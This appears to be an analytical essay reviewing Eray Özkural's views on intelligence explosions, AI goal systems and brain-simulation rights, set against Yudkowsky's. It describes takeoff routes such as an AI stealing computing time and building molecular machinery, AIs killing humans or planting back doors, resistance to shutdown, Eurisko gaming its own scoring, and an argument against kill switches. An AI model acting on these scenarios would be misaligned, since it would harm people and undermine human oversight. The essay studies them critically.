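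Matching the brain's arithmetic would not give anyone a working copy of a brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 24.4 petaflops, over six times Özkural's higher estimate. But the simulated brain cannot learn, because too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain to model those changes. The researchers also drew the synapse strengths from a bell curve instead of measuring them in a person. The simulation ran at roughly 1% of the machines' combined peak of about 2,200 petaflops. Delivering signals between neurons depends mostly on how fast a computer can fetch data from memory, which teraflops per watt does not measure.

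AI also does not have to match the brain's energy efficiency to be useful. A machine that draws 10 kilowatts uses 500 times as much power as a brain, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs a dollar an hour, which is worth paying if the machine can do a scientist's work.

### The turn to bottlenecks

In *Godseed*, Özkural doubts that a singularity, the popular name for the infinity point, will ever occur. He first posted the essay in 2014, but the later version cites a 2015 paper, so he may have written this passage in 2015 or later. He now expects "a higher technological plateau", with physical bottlenecks slowing progress heavily after 2030. He thinks computers much faster than a brain will come, but only after many decades, because experiments and manufacturing take time however clever the researchers are.

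Özkural offers little evidence for the 2030 date. The trends of 2013 pointed to a singularity by 2035, and in the abstract of the 2018 probe paper he infers from this early date that bottlenecks may get in the way. An incredible result is a good reason to distrust the equations, as Solomonoff did, but it doesn't show which assumption fails or when.

The mechanism is sound, though. Suppose that thinking makes up 90% of the work on a new chip, and experiments and manufacturing the other 10%. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the whole project goes only about ten times faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a more general result. Growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chip factories take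 years to build, so a loop that includes building them cannot produce such growth.

However, this only rules out a literal infinity. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of progress in five years would be a twentyfold speedup, which is possible even with quite serious bottlenecks.

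Özkural also objects to the idea that a takeoff could start in one place. Solomonoff's theory concerns the whole globe, he says, so it is pseudo-science to imagine a takeoff in a garage, a giant company or even a single nation. (In the same passage he says that paying for one would take a very large nation "at the very minimum", so it is not clear that he rules nations out completely.)

This view goes back to Özkural's 2011 paper, in which he pictured civilisation as one large intelligence searching for solutions. Researchers who keep their results to themselves repeat each other's work, which is why several people often make the same invention at nearly the same time. He wanted free software licences, patent reform and, once machines matched the computer science community, possibly shorter protection for intellectual property. He thought no company could or should monopolise the knowledge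 needed for the hardest problems. This is a reasonable case that sharing speeds up progress for the world as a whole, but it does not show that a secretive company will fall behind, because such a company can read everyone else's published work while withholding its own.

### The limits that physics sets

Bottlenecks delay progress, but only physical limits could end it. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, tried to derive such limits for a machine that learns by Solomonoff's method. He measures a computation's volume, space and energy as well as its running time. Volume is the number of cubic metres the computation occupies multiplied by the number of seconds it occupies them. Space is the most room it needs at any one moment, and energy is the total it consumes. Some of his results require the computation to contain all its own resources, which rules out a power cord or an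 internet connection.

His main theorem is apparently what he calls the "black-hole equation". It gives the energy needed to find the rule behind some data by Levin search:

E = (d·V + m·S·c²) × 2^H

V is the volume of one run of the correct program, and S is the space that program needs. The constant d is the energy used per unit of volume, m is the density of the hardware, and c is now the speed of light. So d·V is the energy spent on computing, and m·S·c² is the energy equivalent of the computer's mass. H is the information content of the rule in bits. Özkural puts the energy actually required between E and 2E.

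The factor 2^H is far larger than everything in the brackets. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. Özkural calculates from this that a search without prior knowledge cannot be sure of finding a rule of more than about 398 bits, even if the rule's program runs in a single step.

The physical limits on computing are too high to give any reason to doubt a takeoff. Özkural cites a quantum limit of about 3 × 10^33 operations per joule, nearly 10^21 times the 5 × 10^12 that a brain performs at 5 teraflops per watt. Conventional computers have a much lower limit, because erasing a bit always uses a minimum amount of energy. But even a computer that erased a thousand bits in every operation could, at room temperature, become about 70,000 times as efficient as that brain. Özkural says in *Godseed* that nobody will get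 near the physical limits soon.

The 2^H term would have given Özkural a better argument against an explosion. If hardware improved all the way from the brain's efficiency to the quantum limit, a machine searching from scratch could find rules only about 69 bits longer than before. Returns that poor would rule out an explosion. But Özkural insists that a practical machine must build on what it has already learned, which lowers the remaining H. It is an open question how far an AI could continue this way before the next discovery became too hard, and it can't be settled with his equation.

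### A self-improving design of his own

Özkural does not object to self-improvement as such, and in *Omega* (2018) proposed a general AI system designed to improve itself. Omega has a library of problem-solving methods, from simple statistics to neural networks. It runs many of them in parallel and gives more time to those more likely to succeed. After every task, it updates its memory and looks for better methods by splitting problems into parts and combining old methods into new ones. It can inspect the code of its own modules and use its record of past tasks to test whether a change would have helped. Özkural suggests energy efficiency as one goal for these improvements.

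Much of Omega was still a plan. Two of its eight programming and modelling languages worked, and Özkural left the core component, which does the learning, largely unexplained. He expected near-human performance to require several petaflops. He wanted people to run the software on their own computers and earn fees in a digital token, so that Omega could serve users worldwide.

Özkural's doubts are about the speed and location of a takeoff, but his own design, Omega, makes both doubts harder to defend. A new problem-solving method is software, which doesn't need a factory. Spreading the hardware around the world does not spread control, because whoever writes the code can still decide what all those computers do. In Omega's case, that would have been Özkural's small company.

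### The case for a fast, local takeoff

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI gains when it uses its improvements to improve itself further. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a few of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

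Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more computing than the last, much as in Levin search, and self-improvement stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky attributes roughly the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the matter online in late 2008. Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Özkural's later position is a slow version of combustion.

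Yudkowsky has two main reasons for taking the explosion seriously. First, evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence need not be exponentially harder to produce. Second, people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. It would start by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on existing computers. Later it might design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular machinery. New chip factories would come only after that.

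This avoids Özkural's manufacturing bottleneck in the early stages, the ones that matter for whether people could respond. It also undermines his argument about the whole globe. Solomonoff modelled an entire research community, but Yudkowsky explicitly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speedup of technology. The scope of Solomonoff's equations is therefore not evidence of what a single AI could or couldn't do.

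But Yudkowsky does not show that the returns are high enough. He calls the question an open problem and asks for growth models that historical evidence could refute. The evidence from evolution is weak, because different things may be difficult for natural selection and for engineers. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI solving protein structure prediction after it had already improved itself enormously, but in 2020 DeepMind largely solved it with AlphaFold, a specialised program. This is closer to the future of useful tools that Özkural expected.

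### The evidence of 2026

AI now helps to build its successors. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This feedback loop weakens Özkural's view that a hard takeoff is too improbable to take seriously. But its existence doesn't show how large the returns are, and it is as compatible with what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence combustion as with an intelligence explosion.

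The growth of computing power fits Özkural's bottlenecks better. Nvidia's chips took about four years to double their efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic, far longer than Koomey's 18 months. Designers made up most of the difference by using shorter numbers, but they cannot keep doing so because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Most of those years came before AI did much research, so they do not test Solomonoff's prediction that progress speeds up once machines contribute to it.

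Özkural's best support is that the leading companies are close to one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the most capable, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind.

The companies have stronger models that they have not released, and the gap between those could be larger than the gap between the public ones. Özkural's 2011 point about simultaneous inventions gives some reason to expect a small gap there too, because companies working on the same problems tend to find the same solutions at about the same time.

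Still, the position of three American companies makes it hard to argue that rapid progress requires the whole globe, or that only a very large nation could pay for it, although the companies' chips depend on suppliers in several countries.

A short lead would also matter more if research sped up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace. The close race of 2026 suggests that no company has taken off alone so far, but it is much weaker evidence that none could.

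## Which goals Özkural would give an autonomous AI

Özkural thinks most AI needs no goals of its own, but he accepts that some machines, such as a probe alone in a distant star system, would have to act for themselves. In *Godseed*, he therefore asks whether any goal could make a fully autonomous AI, far more intelligent than people, do only good. He rejects the usual answer, that such an AI should serve human values, and looks for goals that any civilised species could accept, including extraterrestrials.

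### Why not human values?

Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" is a superintelligent system that brings about a good outcome for people. Özkural thinks this places too much faith in humanity, which he describes as apes with irrational instincts living among complicated technology. If society degenerated, an AI meant to make people happy might devote everything to petty pursuits, and greedy people would quickly exploit an obedient one. He also expects people to eventually become machines, so an AI that always preferred humans to machines could discriminate against our descendants.

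His main target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should follow people's improved wishes instead of their present ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. A CEV system would correct all of humanity's wishes in this way, while also considering the kind of people we wish we were, and would act where the corrected wishes agree. A strong wish held by 10% of people could cancel a weak one held by 60%. If its predictions became too chaotic, the system would stop and call a programmer or shut itself down.

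Özkural asks whether such an AI would explore other stars or waste its resources on luxury homes and sports cars. Yudkowsky had already answered this type of objection. A person who finds a future full of sports cars contemptible is making a human judgement, and CEV is meant to follow that judgement. Özkural also wonders whether people might one day tell the AI to dismantle itself, a possibility Yudkowsky regards as a safety feature.

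These answers work only if most people would agree with one another after enough thought. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends that the AI leave alone whatever people would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings. But Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious problem with one way of settling disagreements, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note he added in 2023. Suppose disagreements are settled by bargaining based on people's extrapolated wishes, and if the bargaining fails, one person picked at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the expected value of failed bargaining is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so the other 99% would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepts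 this as a decisive reason not to set up the bargaining that way. The problem supports Özkural's worry about building an AI on everybody's wishes, though it doesn't refute CEV in general.

### Eleven goals and how they fail

Özkural uses the term "meta-rule" for the single top-level goal from which an AI derives all its other goals. He considers eleven meta-rules and ignores the question of how the AI became intelligent enough to carry them out.

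The two most generous goals are to preserve and spread life and culture, and to maximise the number of free minds. An AI with the first goal would seed barren planets with life and help their societies develop science. But it would not be our servant, and if people threatened the Earth's biosphere it might "decimate humans to heal the earth". An AI with the second goal would protect every mind, weak or strong, but the easiest way to increase their number is to fill the universe with identical small minds. Özkural would therefore require variety and define a minimum standard for a civilised mind, perhaps in a constitution. Even then, he thinks a huge number of new cultures could use up resources and compete for what was left.

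Two other goals, maximising intelligence and maximising wisdom, would suit a scientist. Özkural defines intelligence as the ability to predict, so an AI that maximised it would try only to predict better. He compares such an AI to a cancer that would use up the matter and energy of the solar system and then expand outwards. An AI that maximised wisdom, roughly the amount of true information it holds, might torture people to measure how much pain they can stand, or consume whole star systems to store them in digital form.

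Özkural takes four goals from living things. An AI that tries only to survive has the same aim as every organism. It might be quite peaceful if it had a star's energy to live on, but it might also see every other intelligent being as a threat and get rid of them all, "humans first". Özkural's later theory of intelligence favours an agent whose only aim is to survive. An AI that seeks pleasure would lie, steal and murder to get it. One modelled on a human could turn out like Gandhi or Hitler. One that speeds up evolution would produce many kinds of mind in the hope that the cooperative ones last longest, although predators could evolve too.

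The last three concern power. An AI that maximised energy production might turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace, and one that maximised control would put a back door in every device and living thing. An AI that maximised its capital could make useful investments and spread prosperity, or wage wars and subvert governments to secure its profits. Özkural calls the enslavement of mankind to such a machine "the ultimate evil", then remarks that human society may already be a capitalist intelligence of this kind and hasn't completely destroyed itself yet.

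Özkural had planned to rank the goals from benevolent to malevolent but couldn't. The energy AI might make a good energy ministry, while the AI that seeks wisdom might become a torturer. He concludes that no rule on his list is purely good or purely evil. Most of the failures happen because the AI maximises one quantity without limit, so anything that quantity leaves out becomes raw material or an obstacle. How noble the goal is has little effect on this.

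This weakens his case for leaving human values out. Özkural can see that torture for the sake of knowledge is a failure because he already cares about pain, but pain is not part of the goal of maximising wisdom. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that a short list of good principles makes sense to people only because they share hundreds of other concerns, and that an AI would disregard everything missing from the list. He also complained that nobody who proposed such a list asked what would happen if it was wrong. Özkural does ask this, and most of the rest of *Godseed* is about what to do in that case.

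### The remedies

Özkural first suggests making the goals selfless. The survival AI would then protect everyone's survival, and the capitalist AI would increase everyone's wealth or share it fairly. Selfless goals remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but the goal of preserving life and culture was already selfless and could still lead to mass killing. An AI that protected everyone's survival might also lock people up for their own safety. Yudkowsky cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from all harm and take away their liberty.

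Özkural also proposes giving an AI several goals that balance one another. He thinks preserving life and culture is his best rule partly because it combines two aims. A model in *On the fragility of values* helps show that balance protects the goals designers include very well, but not the ones they leave out. Suppose that a good world needs a hundred things, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and that the AI scores a world by whichever of them is in shortest supply. With 100 units of effort, it would give one unit to each. If the designers forget autonomy, the AI can give the other 99 things about 1.01 units each and autonomy none, which raises its score by about 1% while people lose their freedom.

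Budgets are more promising because they don't require a complete list. Özkural would limit an AI to a fixed region, time and amount of energy, and then have it wait for a new command. He calls such a system semi-autonomous. He and Yudkowsky are closer here than *Godseed* suggests, since Arbital says CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt and the first advanced AI should probably carry out limited tasks. But a budget only limits how much an AI can use, and some great harms, such as releasing a virus, need very little energy.

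For this reason Özkural adds a rule of non-interference, which he compares to the "prime directive" of *Star Trek*. In its most mathematical form, the AI would try to keep other agents' behaviour statistically independent of its own, meaning that its actions would not change the probability of theirs. No useful machine could obey this strictly, because even an AI that supplied electricity would affect whether people turned on their lamps. Özkural admits that an agent with only this constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", and he wants to add social instincts.

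One such instinct is attachment, an idea Özkural takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The designers would choose a person as the AI's role model, and the AI would enjoy being near that person and learn by imitation. Something like pride and shame would help it learn ethical rules. This could teach an AI many things that nobody knows how to write down. But it reintroduces the human values that Özkural wanted to avoid, including the bad ones. It also gives the role model a lot of power, and he had warned that corrupt people would exploit obedient machines.

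Özkural's most ambitious remedy, which he takes from the AI researcher Waser (2014), is a society of agents that are responsible for their actions. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that morality serves to restrain selfishness and make cooperation possible. Waser would make this an AI's purpose and support it with moral emotions that the AI could not change. He gives the example of Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable idea, and the programmers eventually had to stop the program from changing some of its code. Waser also wants each AI to have an emotional aversion to having no equals.

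Waser had argued earlier that a sufficiently advanced AI would cooperate anyway, because it would foresee people attacking it if it didn't. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) replied that greater intelligence would probably not make an AI benevolent unless someone had designed it to be. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) summarises Joshua Fox's point that self-interested good behaviour depends on others who can monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. Waser answers that many different minds do better than a single huge one, so sociability will win eventually. But he grants that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath "for long enough to be a problem".

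A society of AIs could fill this gap, because the AIs might be able to police one another even if people couldn't police them. Its members would need roughly equal power, so the idea depends on Özkural being right that no single AI will become far more powerful than the rest in a hard takeoff. The AIs would also need some reason to include people in their agreement. Özkural would also test each AI's moral behaviour and inspect how it works, since passing the test might not be enough. He suggests that a "trans-sapient state of sorts" could enforce the rules, which is odd because the same essay condemns a UN-controlled AI as a dictatorship.

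### A power station with limits

As an example of how budgets and non-interference work together, suppose an AI's goal is to produce as much electricity as possible. Its designers give it ten square kilometres of land, one year, and 100 gigawatt-hours of energy to build and run its equipment, and they forbid it to interfere with anyone.

The land limit stops the AI from covering the planet with reactors, and the deadline stops it from growing forever. The energy limit works only if the energy the AI generates and uses itself also counts towards it, because otherwise the AI could use the output of each generator to build the next. The non-interference rule stops the AI from evicting its neighbours, taking a town's water, or fighting off an engineer who comes to turn it off early. This last restriction matters because resistance to being switched off is one of the drives Omohundro expected.

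Several problems remain. If the rule doesn't cover harm that appears after the deadline, the AI has a reason to save money on a dam that will burst in the third year. The AI could also pay contractors to use their own fuel on their own land, and the designers would have to decide whether that use counts against the budget.

The smoke from its chimneys is harder to deal with. One version of Özkural's rule forbids any action that shortens anyone's life, which would rule out practically every power station. Another forbids only physical damage to others, and if that doesn't include slow damage from smoke, the AI can burn the dirtiest coal. A sensible rule would lie somewhere in between, but to write it the designers would need to use human values to decide how much pollution is acceptable for how much electricity.

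Electricity companies raise the same questions, and the law handles them tolerably well. Limits don't have to be perfect to be worth having. An AI that kept to these limits could do serious local damage but could not consume the solar system. MIRI's worry about a very clever AI getting around its limits still applies.

### Too improbable to consider?

In the abstract of the October 2016 revision of *Godseed*, Özkural finds the assumptions behind AI catastrophe unlikely, but also finds that goals that seem benevolent "may pose significant risk". These claims seem to conflict, and the essay states both more bluntly. He calls the argument for human extinction "not truly worthy of our consideration", and a few pages later he describes an AI that consumes the solar system to make better predictions.

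The claims are compatible if the second is conditional. A badly chosen goal leads to disaster if an AI has full autonomy, enormous power and no limits on how far it pursues the goal. Özkural thinks designers can avoid giving an AI that autonomy, and that no single AI will acquire that much power. This is probably what he means, since he advises against full autonomy.

But on this reading, Özkural concedes a lot to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He dismisses the paperclip maximiser because nobody competent would choose such a silly goal, then shows that a love of wisdom can end just as badly. His examples also count against his claim that more intelligence leads to better ethics, because the most intelligent AI among them, the one that maximises intelligence, has no regard for life. He admits that we cannot know what a much greater intelligence would do with the goals we gave it. So his confidence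 has to come almost entirely from his two predictions about autonomy and power.

Özkural's own plans make those predictions less reassuring. He wants semi-autonomous AI to run power supplies, farming, whole cities and every government ministry, and he suggests projects to clean the oceans or cool the atmosphere. A machine that cools the atmosphere would need a large budget and would interfere with everyone on Earth. Özkural says these systems would stay subservient and people could observe and change them as they ran. These plans differ greatly from his LessWrong comment, in which he wanted humans to stay in charge.

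### What a brain simulation would experience

Özkural makes one exception to his preference for limited machines. A brain simulation, a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain, would be a fully autonomous person, and he thinks it should have rights. It may be less alarming than other autonomous AI because, according to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's argument, AI developed from brain emulation would at least begin with something like our values. But the case for its rights depends largely on whether it would experience anything.

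*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018; first posted in February 2014) discusses a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace the neurons in someone's brain with electronic ones that give the same output for every input. The person goes on talking and behaving as before. Hans Moravec thought that the person's experience would not change either. Minsky agreed, and argued that a complete simulation would say it was conscious and that we would have no reason to think it was lying. John Searle thought the experience would gradually vanish, because he believed it depends on what the brain is made of.

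Özkural takes a position between them. He thinks the simulation would have experience, but that it might feel quite different from ours. He relies on pan-experientialism, the theory that every physical system has some experience, although only a system that also thinks is conscious. To separate experience from consciousness, he imagines an evil alien who shuffles all the connections in your brain while you sleep. You would lose your memory and intelligence, but he thinks you would probably still have some chaotic experience. A computer is a physical system, so on this theory it has experience, and an accurate simulation would organise that experience much as the brain does.

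Özkural expects the difference because he thinks mental states are physical states, and a chip's physical states are unlike a brain's. Drugs and anaesthetics show that brain chemistry affects experience, and a simulation might leave out some of that chemistry. He compares the change to copying a 35 mm film into a digital format, which keeps the picture but changes the medium. The simulation wouldn't notice the change, because it would replay its old memories in the new medium too. It would sincerely report that nothing had changed, so we could not use its reports to tell whether Moravec or Özkural was right.

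Özkural's inference from different physics to different experience is weaker than he thinks. He says that anyone who denies it must be a dualist, someone who believes the mind is more than physical. But each mental state can be a physical state even if two different physical states produce the same experience, just as an abacus and a calculator can both represent the number five. Özkural himself doubts that every physical detail matters, since he sees no good reason why the energy-producing parts of a neuron should affect what we feel.

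The main objection to the idea that a simulation could have experiences is that a computer can model a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet, so perhaps it can also model pain without any pain occurring. Özkural accepts part of the comparison, but replies that the computer is still a real physical object, with real states arranged in the same logical pattern as the brain's. That pattern is enough if experience is like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator gives real sums, but not if experience is like rain.

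According to pan-experientialism, every computer and every rock has some experience, but a case for rights requires a single mind that can suffer or be deprived of something. Özkural therefore has to assume that the right organisation combines scattered bits of experience into one mind, whatever the material. This assumption is reasonable and close to Minsky's view, but nobody knows how to test it.

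### Rights without a kill switch

In *Godseed*, Özkural gives more practical reasons for granting such simulations personhood. A simulated person would already understand human conventions and could take responsibility for its actions. He also regards simulation as the only practical route to immortality, and asks what the point of his immortal form would be without rights. Özkural says that Bostrom demands kill switches, and that he himself would never allow one in his own simulation.

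This argument is strong if a simulation has experience and a person's memories, because a kill switch would let someone else end that person's life at will. It doesn't matter much whether the experience feels the same as ours, since a bat's experience is probably very unlike a human's and people can still be cruel to bats. Özkural's opponents Bostrom and Yudkowsky also discuss how to assess whether an AI has moral status, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

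Özkural's position seems to conflict with his earlier remark on LessWrong that nobody needs artificial persons. He could reply that a simulation isn't an artificial person because it continues the life of an existing one. That reply would not cover autonomous AIs with no human original. He is stricter about those, and says we should allow them only if we are certain of their psychological qualities.

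Simulating a human mind does little to guarantee safety, though. Özkural calls human-like AI "a wild card", and expects simulated people to change their basic goals after they stop needing food or fearing death. They could also copy themselves, which would make a dangerous one much harder to stop than a dangerous human. Societies imprison violent people without claiming a right to kill them, and a court could similarly pause a simulation and save its state. Özkural's objection to a kill switch is much weaker against a reversible pause, but he does not discuss this option.
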